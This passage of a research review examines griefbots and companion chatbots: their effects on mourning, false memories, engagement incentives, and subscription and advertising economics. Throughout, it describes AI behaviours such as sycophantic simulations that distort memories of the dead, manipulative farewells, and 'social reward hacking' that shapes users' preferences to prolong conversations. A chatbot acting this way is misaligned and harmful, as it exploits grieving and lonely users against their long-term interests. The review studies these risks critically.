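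Researchers also know little about griefbot users who have prolonged grief disorder. None of the three interview studies selected people with the disorder or tracked symptoms with a standard questionnaire. The nearest evidence comes from a survey of bereaved people in *I Want My Loved One Back Virtually* (Kawashima, Kempe and Koga, 2023). Manevich and Haber report that those who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead had more symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. The survey measured the wish for such a bond, not the use of a griefbot, so it does not show that griefbots are harmful. The people who yearn most for the dead may simply be the ones who most want a simulation. If they are also the most likely to use one, a trial that excluded them would miss the users who matter most.

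People who tried a griefbot and gave it up are also missing. Li and Lan accepted only people who had used one for at least a month, which would have excluded anyone who deleted the app after a distressing first conversation. To find them, researchers would have to recruit mourners before they first use a griefbot and keep in touch with those who stop.

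## Could a simulation of the dead make mourning harder?

A griefbot could make mourning harder if it helped someone avoid accepting a death, filled their memory with things the dead person never did, or came from a company that earned more the longer they used it. Philosophers have developed these arguments in detail, but hardly anyone has tested them on mourners. The arguments count more against particular ways of designing and selling griefbots than against talking to a simulation at all.

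### Keeping up old habits

The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler think griefbots can help some people mourn. They imagine Stella, who talks every night to a simulation of her late grandmother, Jean. Stella describes her day, shares secrets and finds Jean's voice soothing.

Their argument starts with what mourners lose, including "habits of intimacy" such as ringing a grandmother after work. A lasting bond with the dead can be healthy, and people already sustain such bonds by rereading letters or talking to photographs. A griefbot lets Stella keep some of her old habits with Jean, so it can sustain a healthy bond too.

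Other philosophers worry that mourners will treat griefbots as replacements for the dead. Krueger and Osler reply that a griefbot gives back too little to replace a person, and that its users know they are pretending. Hatherley and colleagues quote them comparing the conversations to "a game of make-believe".

However, users can know that a griefbot is a pretence and still react as if it were real. Joshua Barbeau, who made a chatbot of his late fiancée, knew it was not really her but added that "your emotions are not an intellectual thing". Hatherley and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that users do treat griefbots as fiction from the claim that they should. They also describe a proposal by Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story, who compare a griefbot to an actor in a play that the audience can join, and suggest that it should sometimes drop the role and check on the user. But a play ends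 at a set time, whereas Stella can talk to Jean every night for as long as the service runs.

### Accepting the death

In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, Lindemann (2022) uses Stella's case to reach a gloomier conclusion. In her account, mourners at first live in two worlds, one in which the person still seems within reach and one in which the person is dead. They recover as the two worlds merge, which requires accepting the death emotionally as well as intellectually. A griefbot makes it easy to go on pretending that the person is within reach. For example, a man who used to text his father about his problems can still do so and get an answer. Griefbots may therefore delay acceptance and, in some people, lead to prolonged grief disorder.

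Lindemann acknowledges that she has no empirical evidence for this. Her argument makes a delay plausible but doesn't establish how long it would last. People often pretend for a moment that someone is still alive, and in the dual-process model, breaks from the loss are part of coping. A man who texts his simulated father for ten minutes and then does his tax return may be coping well. Lindemann's concern applies more to someone who turns to the griefbot whenever the pain is strong, because they may never learn to bear it alone.

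*A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) defends a similar conclusion using predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and learns from its mistakes. On this theory, a mourner might stop expecting replies from the dead only after many silences, and a griefbot would interrupt those silences. But the paper also relies on the Freudian view of successful grief, which the studies in *Continuing Bonds* called into question.

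Researchers could test this disagreement by randomly assigning mourners to use a griefbot or reread old letters, and asking them each month how hard the death is to believe. Such disbelief is one of the American criteria for prolonged grief disorder. It should fade more slowly in the griefbot group if Lindemann is right, but at a similar rate in both groups if Krueger and Osler are right that users know they are pretending.

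### A bond that a company can switch off

Lindemann also argues that a griefbot makes a mourner's bond with the dead less secure. As people grieve, they usually come to carry the relationship within them as a comforting presence. Letters can support that change, but unlike a griefbot, they cannot answer new questions. If Stella relies on a griefbot to feel close to Jean, part of the bond stays outside her, and she would lose that part if the service closed. This makes her dependent on the griefbot and less free to stop using it.

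Supporters of griefbots start from the same idea of an inner bond but predict the opposite effect. SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* describes the hope that griefbots will ease the move from an outer relationship with the dead to an inner one. It also reports an objection from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT: "in holding on, we can't make them part of ourselves".

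Turkle's objection seems too broad, since people keep wedding rings and old voicemails and still develop an inner bond with the dead. A griefbot might differ from these keepsakes because the mourner no longer has to imagine what the dead person would say. Without a griefbot, Stella would have to ask herself what Jean would have advised, and with enough practice she might hear the answer in her own head.

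Stopping could also be painful. Undark raises the possibility that mourners would face "a second death", and Lindemann thinks a sudden stop could return people to an earlier stage of grief. Defenders can point to users who lose interest unprompted, such as Anthony, who feels he is outgrowing his simulated cousin. But researchers do not seem to have counted how many people stop easily and how many try and fail.

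A trial with a planned ending would help test Lindemann's worry about an external bond. Participants would agree to stop using the griefbot after three months, and researchers would compare them over the following weeks with mourners who had never used one. If the former users still felt close to the dead person and grieved no more intensely than the others, the worry would look exaggerated.

### Griefbots on prescription

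Lindemann suggests treating griefbots as medical devices. Companies would have to show in trials that their products were safe and beneficial, and only people with prolonged grief disorder could use them, under professional supervision. Newly bereaved people could not use them, because the disorder cannot be diagnosed so soon after a death.

Lindemann would withhold griefbots from people who are coping and give them to people who are not. She reasons that most mourners adjust without help and have more to lose, whereas people with the disorder are already stuck and might benefit from reworking their relationship with the dead. Her example is a South Korean mother, Jang Ji-Sung, who met a virtual-reality figure of her dead seven-year-old daughter for a 2020 television documentary. Jang found the meeting both distressing and comforting, and felt she could finally say goodbye.

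The case is valuable because the main interview studies included no bereaved parents. But the mother met the scripted figure only once, whereas a parent could talk to a griefbot every night and get unscripted replies.

The proposal would also be hard to enforce. Hatherley and colleagues point out that people simulate the dead on Replika and Character.AI, which are not marketed for this purpose. Most of Li and Lan's interviewees used an ordinary assistant, which a prescription rule for dedicated griefbots would not cover.

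Lindemann's rule would make most sense if griefbots helped people with prolonged grief disorder and harmed other mourners. A trial that included both groups could test this. If the effects were similar in both, there would be little reason to make access depend on the diagnosis.

### Which mourners?

Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano, whose work Medical Xpress (2024) describes, regard a griefbot as an "affective scaffold", something outside a person that shapes their emotions, as a playlist can. They think its effect depends on the mourner, their relationship with the dead person and the ways the griefbot fails. A woman who was close to her father might find his simulation soothing, while her brother, whom he used to hit, might find it frightening. A single bad reply can also change the experience, as when a simulation told Christi Angel that her late partner was in hell.

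In *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) argue that people respond differently to a simulation of the dead because they attach different meanings to it. They base this on press reports about users and interviews with potential users.

This view is probably right, but it fits any result unless someone predicts which mourners will get worse. Researchers could name in advance the groups they expect to be vulnerable, such as people who had a troubled relationship with the dead person, and check whether a griefbot affects them differently.

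Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose half the participants had a troubled relationship with the person who died, and the griefbot's effect differed between the two halves by as much as its average effect. Detecting that difference would take about four times as many people as detecting the average effect, because each half gives a less precise estimate and the comparison combines the errors of both.

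### Invented memories

In November 2026 the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward gave the name "mnemonic distortion" to the danger that a griefbot's inventions will become part of how a mourner remembers the dead. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out her argument. A griefbot delivers true and invented statements in the same voice. The familiar details make the invented ones believable, and the mourner often has no way to check them. Some inventions will therefore enter the mourner's memory and may replace earlier memories.

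Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you also believe the parts you had never heard, some of which are false. She thinks mourners are especially vulnerable because grief can impair thinking and people tend to overestimate how accurate chatbots are. Wanting only to feel close to the dead person may not protect them, because if you ask a simulated father about today's news, you come away with a belief about what he would have thought.

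Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without griefbots, and a sister's account of a childhood holiday can change how you remember it. But the sister may have been there. The woman whose simulated grandmother described a windy day and a scarf had nobody left to ask whether those details were true.

An experiment that did not involve grief supports part of the argument. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime. Participants then answered questions, five of them misleading, from a chatbot or in a survey. Belshaw quotes the results in *So far, so dystopian*. A generative chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, the number of false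 memories had not fallen, and the chatbot's users were still more confident in theirs than the control group was.

The researchers deliberately wrote misleading questions, and participants had seen the crime only once. A grandmother someone knew for thirty years should be harder to misremember. But mourners may want to believe what they hear and, as the Colorado sessions suggested, may let a false detail pass if it sounds right.

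Ward considers photographs safer because they add no new claims about the person, but they can still contribute to false memories. In a 2004 experiment by Stephen Lindsay and colleagues, students were more likely to "remember" a childhood prank that the researchers had made up if they also saw a real photograph of their class. The researchers supplied the false story in that experiment, whereas a griefbot can generate one itself.

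Researchers could test Ward's argument on mourners by first recording what each person remembers. Some would then use a generative griefbot, some a system that only plays existing recordings, and some a photograph album. Six months later, all would say what they remembered and where each memory came from. Ward says the risk depends on design, so people who used the generative griefbot should mistake more inventions for memories than people who heard only recordings.

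### When the dead start to agree

A sycophantic griefbot would distort a mourner's memory of the dead person in favour of whatever the mourner wants to hear. If its mistakes were random, it would make the person seem sometimes kinder and sometimes harsher than they were.

Suppose a mother spent ten years telling her son that he was too strict with his children. After her death, he builds a simulation from her affectionate birthday messages and asks it whether he is a good father. It tells him he is a wonderful one. He no longer hears criticism from someone who knew the family well, and if Ward is right, he may gradually come to remember that his mother approved.

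Commercial pressure could have a similar effect. Lindemann writes that the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi worry that a company might make the simulation of a shy person more outgoing so that customers would talk to it for longer. They think this would wrong the dead, who would lose control of their own identity.

An accurate simulation is not always best for the mourner, though. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a therapist might leave out an abusive parent's hostile language to help a patient forgive. They compare this to the liberties actors take when they play historical figures. But the patient in therapy could know what was missing and why, while the son does not know that his chatbot's training made it inclined to agree with him.

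Researchers could measure this bias by simulating people who are still alive. For example, they could ask a mother and a simulation of her the same hundred questions about her son's choices, including some on which she and her son disagree. If the simulation's errors mostly favoured the son, an agreeable griefbot would probably misrepresent the dead in the same way.

### What a monthly fee adds

Unlike a photograph, a griefbot can change to keep a mourner using it. Lindemann points out that a griefbot company could learn which conversations last longest and steer its customers towards them. If the company charges by the month, it earns more from people who keep talking. A griefbot tuned on data about conversation length would produce more of the replies that keep people using it, including replies that make the loss harder to accept.

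A company could earn much more from users who stay longer. At an invented price of $10 a month, someone who stops after three months brings in $30, and someone who stays for five years brings in $600. According to Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn*, a griefbot that people visit compulsively "may be a business success but a psychological trap".

Attachment also makes it profitable to raise prices. A company that raises its fee by half earns more as long as fewer than a third of its customers leave, and Lindemann expects few attached mourners would leave. In *Chatting with the Dead*, Fabry (2024) adds that subscriptions make the length and quality of the contact depend on what mourners can pay. A widow who lost her job might have to accept shorter conversations with a cruder simulation of her husband.

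Manipulative farewells might be especially powerful in a griefbot. A plea to stay in the words of someone's dead mother could be much harder to ignore than the pleas in De Freitas's experiments, which came from a companion the user had only just met.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but there seems to be no published evidence that a griefbot company has trained its product for engagement. Some firms, such as the one behind the short-term service Séance AI, may not want to do so. Researchers could check by saying goodbye to griefbots that charge by the month and to others that charge once, then comparing the replies. If the subscription griefbots did more to keep people talking, that would give some direct support to the worry about incentives.

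### Imagined services and real ones

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three services in 2024 to show what could go wrong with simulations of the dead. In one of them, MaNana, a woman called Bianca talks to a free simulation of her grandmother that carries advertisements. While she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, the simulation tells her to order one from a delivery company instead. Upset, she finds she can delete her account but not the simulation.

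Science News reports that Silicon Intelligence and Super Brain already sell simulations of the dead. There seems to be no documented case of such a simulation advertising in a dead relative's voice.

Stay, another of the imagined services, lets a dying man prepay for a twenty-year simulation of himself without telling his children. His son ignores the invitation and receives a stream of reminders, including emails from the simulation. His daughter finds the simulation comforting at first but later exhausting. The company refuses to switch it off because its contract was with their father.

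*AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that Meta patented a way to simulate a dead person's activity on social media, but said it had no plans to go ahead. This is the closest real counterpart to the unwanted messages.

For now, mourners seem more likely to lose a simulation they want to keep than to be unable to switch off one they don't want. In most of the known cases, users lost access to a chatbot. Project December had to suspend its service temporarily after OpenAI reportedly withdrew its access to GPT-3, and Soulmate's users lost their companions when the app closed.

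The last service, Paren't, simulates a dead mother for her eight-year-old son. It corrects him when he speaks of her in the past tense, and later describes meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska knew of no griefbot service aimed at children, but most AI tools that could be used to make one had no age limit. The software engineer who let his daughter talk to a simulation of her grandfather did something similar, but only on special days.

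### Whose decision is it?

Some philosophers think that restricting griefbots would be disrespectful to mourners. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Podosky argues against restriction and calls the problem "affective paternalism". Someone making this kind of argument could start from adults' freedom to mourn in ways that others find strange or unwise. They could add that grief does not usually stop people telling fiction from reality and that nobody has shown that griefbots do serious harm, and conclude that adults should be free to use them.

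Acting out a bond with a dead person is much older than chatbots, and this history gives some support to the idea that it can be healthy. Elder, in *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?*, draws on an ancient Chinese debate about funeral and mourning rituals in which people impersonated the dead to help the bereaved. But a ceremony usually brings mourners together and then ends, while a griefbot user may be alone and can carry on indefinitely.

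The argument from freedom is strong against Lindemann's prescription rule, which would keep a widower from using a griefbot in the first months even if he fully understood what it was. It is much weaker against rules for companies. A ban on hidden advertising, for example, would leave him free to talk to a simulation of his wife. Lindemann is also concerned with freedom, since someone who cannot bear to stop using a griefbot is not choosing freely to continue. One mourner's choice can also affect others, as when a relative posts a simulation on social media where the rest of the family will see it.

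Whether adults need protection from their own choices depends partly on how they later judge those choices. Researchers could ask new users how long they intend to use a griefbot, then ask a year later what they did and whether they are glad. If most stopped when they meant to, or were happy to have continued, there would be little case for restricting use. If many had wanted to stop but could not, a time limit agreed at the start might help users stop when they had planned to.

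## Is wanting to keep talking evidence of benefit?

Returning to a chatbot is weak evidence that it helps. People tend to stop using things that do nothing for them, but they also return to things they later regret using. Companies could learn more by asking users afterwards what they think of the time they spent. Every alternative measure also has flaws, and a company competing for users may have little reason to adopt one.

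### The case for trusting users

A woman who has opened a companion app every evening for a year can compare those evenings with the ones before she had it, and she can delete it whenever she likes. If she keeps it, she has presumably judged that it does her good, and she knows far more about her life than a researcher does. OpenAI reasons similarly in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

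Outsiders are often poor judges of what comforts a lonely person. Someone with a busy social life compares a chatbot with dinner among friends, even though a housebound man's alternative is silence. Eighteenth-century critics warned that novels would corrupt the young women who read them, but few people now think those readers needed protection.

Trials report averages, so they cannot establish whether any one person benefits. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others and little difference for the rest.

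These are good reasons to let adults decide whether to use a chatbot, but weaker reasons for a company to count every extra minute as a success. The woman may have decided to open the app without deciding to stay for an hour.

### Minutes that users regret

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The paper models a person as having an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever comes next, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. It counts the reflective self's wishes as what the person really wants. The paper is about social media, but the reasoning also applies to chatbots.

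Suppose a company tries two versions of a companion chatbot on the same user and asks her the next day which minutes she was glad to have spent. Each minute she endorses counts as +1 and each minute she regrets as −0.5. Version A keeps her talking for 50 minutes, and she endorses 20 and regrets 30, for a total of +5. Version B keeps her for 15 minutes and she endorses them all, for a total of +15. A company that measures engagement would choose A, although B did her three times as much good by this measure.

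Different numbers can bring the two rankings together.

| Version A's 50 minutes | Total for A | Total for B | Better for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 endorsed, 30 regretted at −0.5 | +5 | +15 | B |
| 20 endorsed, 30 regretted at −0.1 | +17 | +15 | A |
| 30 endorsed, 20 regretted at −0.5 | +20 | +15 | A |

If she endorses 20 of the 50 minutes, A is better as long as the harm from each regretted minute is less than about 0.17. If the harm stays at 0.5, A is better once she endorses at least 27 minutes.

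These totals leave out how she spends the 35 minutes that B saves her. If she spends them lying awake and miserable, at −0.4 a minute, B's total falls to +1 and A becomes the better option.

### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows where the regretted minutes come from. Here an exchange is one message and the chatbot's reply.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning for a chatbot |
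|---|---|---|
| v | Value | Average benefit of an exchange while the user still has a reason to be there |
| W | Outside option | What the user would gain by doing something else instead |
| q | Span | Chance, after each exchange, that the user still has a reason to go on |
| p | Moreishness | Chance that a reply draws the user into another exchange regardless |

At first the user gains from the conversation, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average. Then she has what she came for, but she carries on for as long as the replies keep drawing her in, which adds p/(1 − p) exchanges. She gains nothing from these and loses the chance to do something else:

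average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If she expects the net benefit to be negative, her reflective self does not open the app at all.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0. She has ten exchanges on average, with a net benefit of 10. The company then makes a change that raises the average to 14 exchanges. With the same 14 exchanges in the company's logs, her net benefit rises to 14 if the chatbot now gives her more that is worth talking about (q rises to about 0.93), but falls to 6 if its replies have only become harder to leave (p rises to 0.8).

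A livelier chatbot may be both more enjoyable and harder to leave. In the next table, value rises slightly with moreishness, and W and q stay the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Value (v) | Average exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 2.32 | 14 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 19 | 4.6 |
| 0.93 | 2.37 | 23 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.38 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

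Some moreishness benefits her here because it comes with better conversations. But a company that kept adjusting the chatbot to lengthen conversations would raise moreishness to about 0.93, where she gains almost nothing. Slightly beyond that, she would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit.

They also prove that when the most engaging version is worse for users than the best available one, it must be more moreish, or offer less value per exchange while keeping people interested for longer, or both. A chatbot does the second when it spreads over thirty messages some advice that would fit in three. If no version is very moreish and all offer about the same value per exchange, the version people use most will be close to the best for them. The company in the model wants only to make users happy, and goes wrong because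 it mistakes their behaviour for their wishes.

The outside option matters a great deal for lonely people. Suppose W is 1 for a student with friends nearby and 0.2 for a housebound man, with v at 2 and q at 0.9 for both. He loses a fifth as much as the student does from each wasted exchange, which supports the case for not interfering with his use. But the formula implies that she would quit once her conversations overran by more than 10 exchanges on average, while he would stay until his overran by more than 90. His continued use is therefore much weaker evidence than hers of whether the company is treating him well.

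### When the chatbot changes what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit and assume that what users see does not adapt to them during a session. A chatbot's replies do adapt, and they may change what the user wants next. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer might be acceptable alone, but the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and offer more of them. If it does, other explanations may become harder to consider, and the person's later requests for reassurance are partly a result of the earlier answers.

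Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, has proposed the term "socioaffective alignment" for this problem. It means designing an AI to serve people's goals while taking into account how the user and the AI influence each other. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and it usually assumes that those wants are fixed beforehand. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a relationship with an AI changes both what users want and how they judge its replies.

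In social reward hacking, a chatbot uses social cues, such as flattery or a show of closeness, to shape the user's preferences in ways that earn it short-term rewards but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. Nobody has to intend this, because a chatbot rewarded in training for long conversations can succeed by making the user want them.

Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a user. A person's present wishes may conflict with their future interests, so a chatbot has to choose between comforting and challenging them. Their choices may stop being their own if the chatbot has shaped the preferences behind them. They may also want the chatbot's company but still need other people's.

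Friends also change what we want, and usually nobody objects. Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate influence is hard to tell from undue influence. They suggest helping users notice patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse if they knew about them. This could help someone who had drifted into talking until three in the morning. It would help less if the person had come to approve of the habit, and in Kirk's trial a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot did make people expect to seek more AI companionship.

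### What could companies measure instead?

The smallest change would be to ask for ratings later, since a user who presses thumbs-up at midnight may think differently the following week. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But users can still rate flattery highly after a delay. If a chatbot has convinced a man that his brother was at fault, he may still be grateful a week later because he hasn't rung his brother and has heard nothing to change his mind. People who gave up on the chatbot are also less likely to give a later rating.

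A measure of reflective preference would compare how long people want to spend with how long they actually spend. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the gap shows how moreish the product is. They warn against simply minimising it, because someone who never opens the app has no gap either. A chatbot could also close the gap by persuading people to want longer conversations.

A person's calm judgment is not always a better guide than impulse. A widower might enjoy telling a chatbot about his wife and regret it in the morning only because his son would find it pathetic. A company that treated this regret as his real preference would be deferring to his son's opinion.

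Loneliness scores are the closest measure of the problem many of these users have, but they change slowly, and the effects in the trials were small. A company would need about 1,600 people using each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, but a small companion app may not. A company also couldn't tell from the scores which of a thousand replies helped.

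A chatbot trained to lower users' loneliness scores might learn to cheer people up just before they fill in the questionnaire. It might also teach them to expect less of other people, which would lower their scores without giving them any more company. Some would call these lowered expectations a harm, while others would say that someone who is content alone has no problem and that pushing them to see people would be paternalistic.

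The time users spend with other people is a harder measure for a chatbot to inflate, but it can still mislead. A chatbot could raise it by nagging users, or by sending a woman back to a friend who belittles her. To check it reliably, the company might want users' call and location data. The measure would also count against a chatbot that served a housebound user well.

None of these would be safe as the only target. It is probably most sensible to train on one kind of evidence and use another to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Measures of loneliness and human contact suit release decisions, because a company can compare thousands of people when making them. Users could also choose their own measure. If a woman says she wants to see more of her sister, counting their visits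 is a fair test and not very paternalistic.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest easier checks that a company could run without training on the results. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the product is probably valuable but hard to stop using. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they may already have wanted, on reflection, to stop. Longer sessions combined with fewer visits are another bad sign, because people's considered preferences have more influence over whether they start than over when they stop.

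Return visits are better evidence of benefit than long conversations. They are weaker evidence if a notification brings the person back, or if the person has come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

### A mode designed for wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language model providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. Users could ask the chatbot to act as a concierge that does what they say, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

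Consider someone who keeps asking whether a person they like is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Over several weeks, such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, yet a rating of any single reply would never reveal the problem. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train for the longer term:

- Graders could score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. This is the cheapest option, but researchers would first have to check that the features predict better outcomes.
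- A second model could learn to predict from the early part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user, and the chatbot could train on its predictions.
- Developers could wait, ask people whether they felt regret or greater clarity, and train the chatbot to prefer conversations that ended well. This is the most direct method and the most expensive.

Anderson and colleagues answer several objections. They would keep the usual training as the default because most people like it. They want follow-up questions to be voluntary and minimal, since these can be noisy and intrusive, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-run effects. They reply to the charge of paternalism that users would choose the mode and could leave it, although they accept that defaults and labels can still steer people. They doubt that better product design would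 be enough, as others think, because a model trained to please would keep undermining it.

Kleinberg's model helps explain one advantage of asking people to opt in. Someone can choose the coach while calm and reflective, and have it in place before the next quarrel. But the people who most need a candid reply may never choose the coach. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the agreeable chatbot and often thought it was objective.

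The proposal also hasn't been tested in an experiment. The cheapest way to train for wellbeing would be to have a language model write the grading instructions, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for supportiveness, the instructions rewarded validation. Instructions for wellbeing could have the same flaw unless someone checked them against how people's lives went.

### What subscriptions and advertising reward

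Under a flat subscription, extra conversation costs the company money. If a companion costs $10 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 10 cents, a subscriber who talks for five hours leaves the company $9.50, and one who talks for sixty leaves it $4. The company would prefer the first, but it would like both to stay, because a subscriber who stays for years brings in far more than one who leaves after a few months. A flat fee therefore rewards attachment more than time. A company can reduce cancellations by helping people or by making it painful to leave, and both would look the same in its accounts.

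Limits on free use link subscription revenue to the time users spend talking. OpenAI's cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 a month in the United States and offers more messages and memory than the free version. Someone who talks long enough to reach the free limits has the most reason to pay.

Advertising can make a longer conversation bring in more money, because each further answer is another place for an advertisement. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, once said the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements below answers in the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that the advertisements would not influence the answers and said, "We do not optimize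 for time spent in ChatGPT."

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion in August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts annualised revenue at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. The $3 billion figure scales a seasonal peak up to a full year, so revenue may not stay at that level.

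A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's pledge about time spent harder to keep than its other promises on advertising. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that commercial incentives could wear down the early safeguards, as she thinks happened at Facebook.

Advertising gives OpenAI a less direct incentive to prolong conversations with lonely and grieving users than with shoppers. In OpenAI's announced test, advertisements appeared only when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation, and never near sensitive topics such as mental health. An hour of talk about a dead husband might therefore bring in no advertising revenue, but it could make the widow more likely to ask ChatGPT later which washing machine to buy, when an advertisement could appear.

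OpenAI also separates the system that selects advertisements from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This helps protect individual answers from advertisers, but it does not affect whether OpenAI trains the chatbot in ways that lengthen conversations.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and in the same statement described tracking return visits. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as a mark of growth. These statements are compatible, since a company can want short, frequent visits. But a lonely person who returns ten times a day for five minutes would look like a success by both standards.

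Companion companies find it harder to separate attachment from revenue, because many of their customers are paying for a relationship. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive describing something that is always there and never criticises, and asking "how can you not fall in love with that?" They take the remark as a sign that some developers may not prioritise the risks, though it could also simply describe the appeal. They also cite a 2023 estimate that people spent four times as long with Character.AI as with ChatGPT. Replika and Character.AI both sold premium extras when De Freitas and colleagues audited their apps. Chai has been the most open about trying to increase the time people spend on its app, and has published its method for lengthening conversations.

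### Could a company separate the two, and would it?

Engagement is different from benefit, but this does not show how often one occurs without the other. For many uses, such as help with a tax form, someone who returns to the chatbot has probably benefited.

Developers may be able to train a chatbot to benefit users without making them want to keep talking, or the reverse, but the evidence for the first is better. Kirk's trial showed that developers can reduce attachment without making a chatbot less helpful or leaving its users worse off after a month. Training can also raise approval without improving much else. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli, reported that GPT-4o owed much of its appeal to training on users' choices between pairs of replies. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved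 little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

Nobody seems to have shown the reverse, that training a chatbot on long-term wellbeing improves users' lives. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off, so even a chatbot whose advice people trust and follow may not help them. It may also be impossible to fully separate benefit from the desire to keep talking, if whatever makes a chatbot comforting also makes it hard to leave. In the earlier example, the version that was best for the user still made them somewhat inclined to keep talking.

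It is least certain that a competing company would choose users' benefit when it conflicts with keeping them talking. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve it, according to Fortune (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that the head of ChatGPT wanted to expand its use and make it feel "more intuitive and personal". Putting the product before advertising was arguably good for users, but people may also find a more personal chatbot harder to leave. By April 2026 the company had missed its own targets for users and sales and was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A version that helped people more but brought them back less would be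 expensive for a company in that position.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI retired GPT-4o two months before that report, although its most attached users protested. Companies also have selfish reasons for restraint, since they risk lawsuits, damage to their reputations and the loss of people who feel used. But in Kleinberg's model, the threat of leaving protects the student far better than the housebound man. Anderson and colleagues want companies that sell a wellbeing mode to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. If OpenAI did this for ChatGPT as a whole and named the measures it uses to decide which versions to release, outsiders could begin to check its pledge about time spent.

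## Which changes to design and law protect users, and do they work?

Developers can train a chatbot to encourage emotional reliance less often, but no company seems to have shown that its users become less lonely or less dependent as a result. Most laws deal with disclosure, crises and children. China's rules also forbid companies to make adults emotionally dependent. Nobody appears to have evaluated any of these laws.

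### Retraining on emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to change how it answered people who were in distress or strongly attached to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote guides to good and bad replies, asked outside experts to review them, trained the model further and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from use that shows signs of attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

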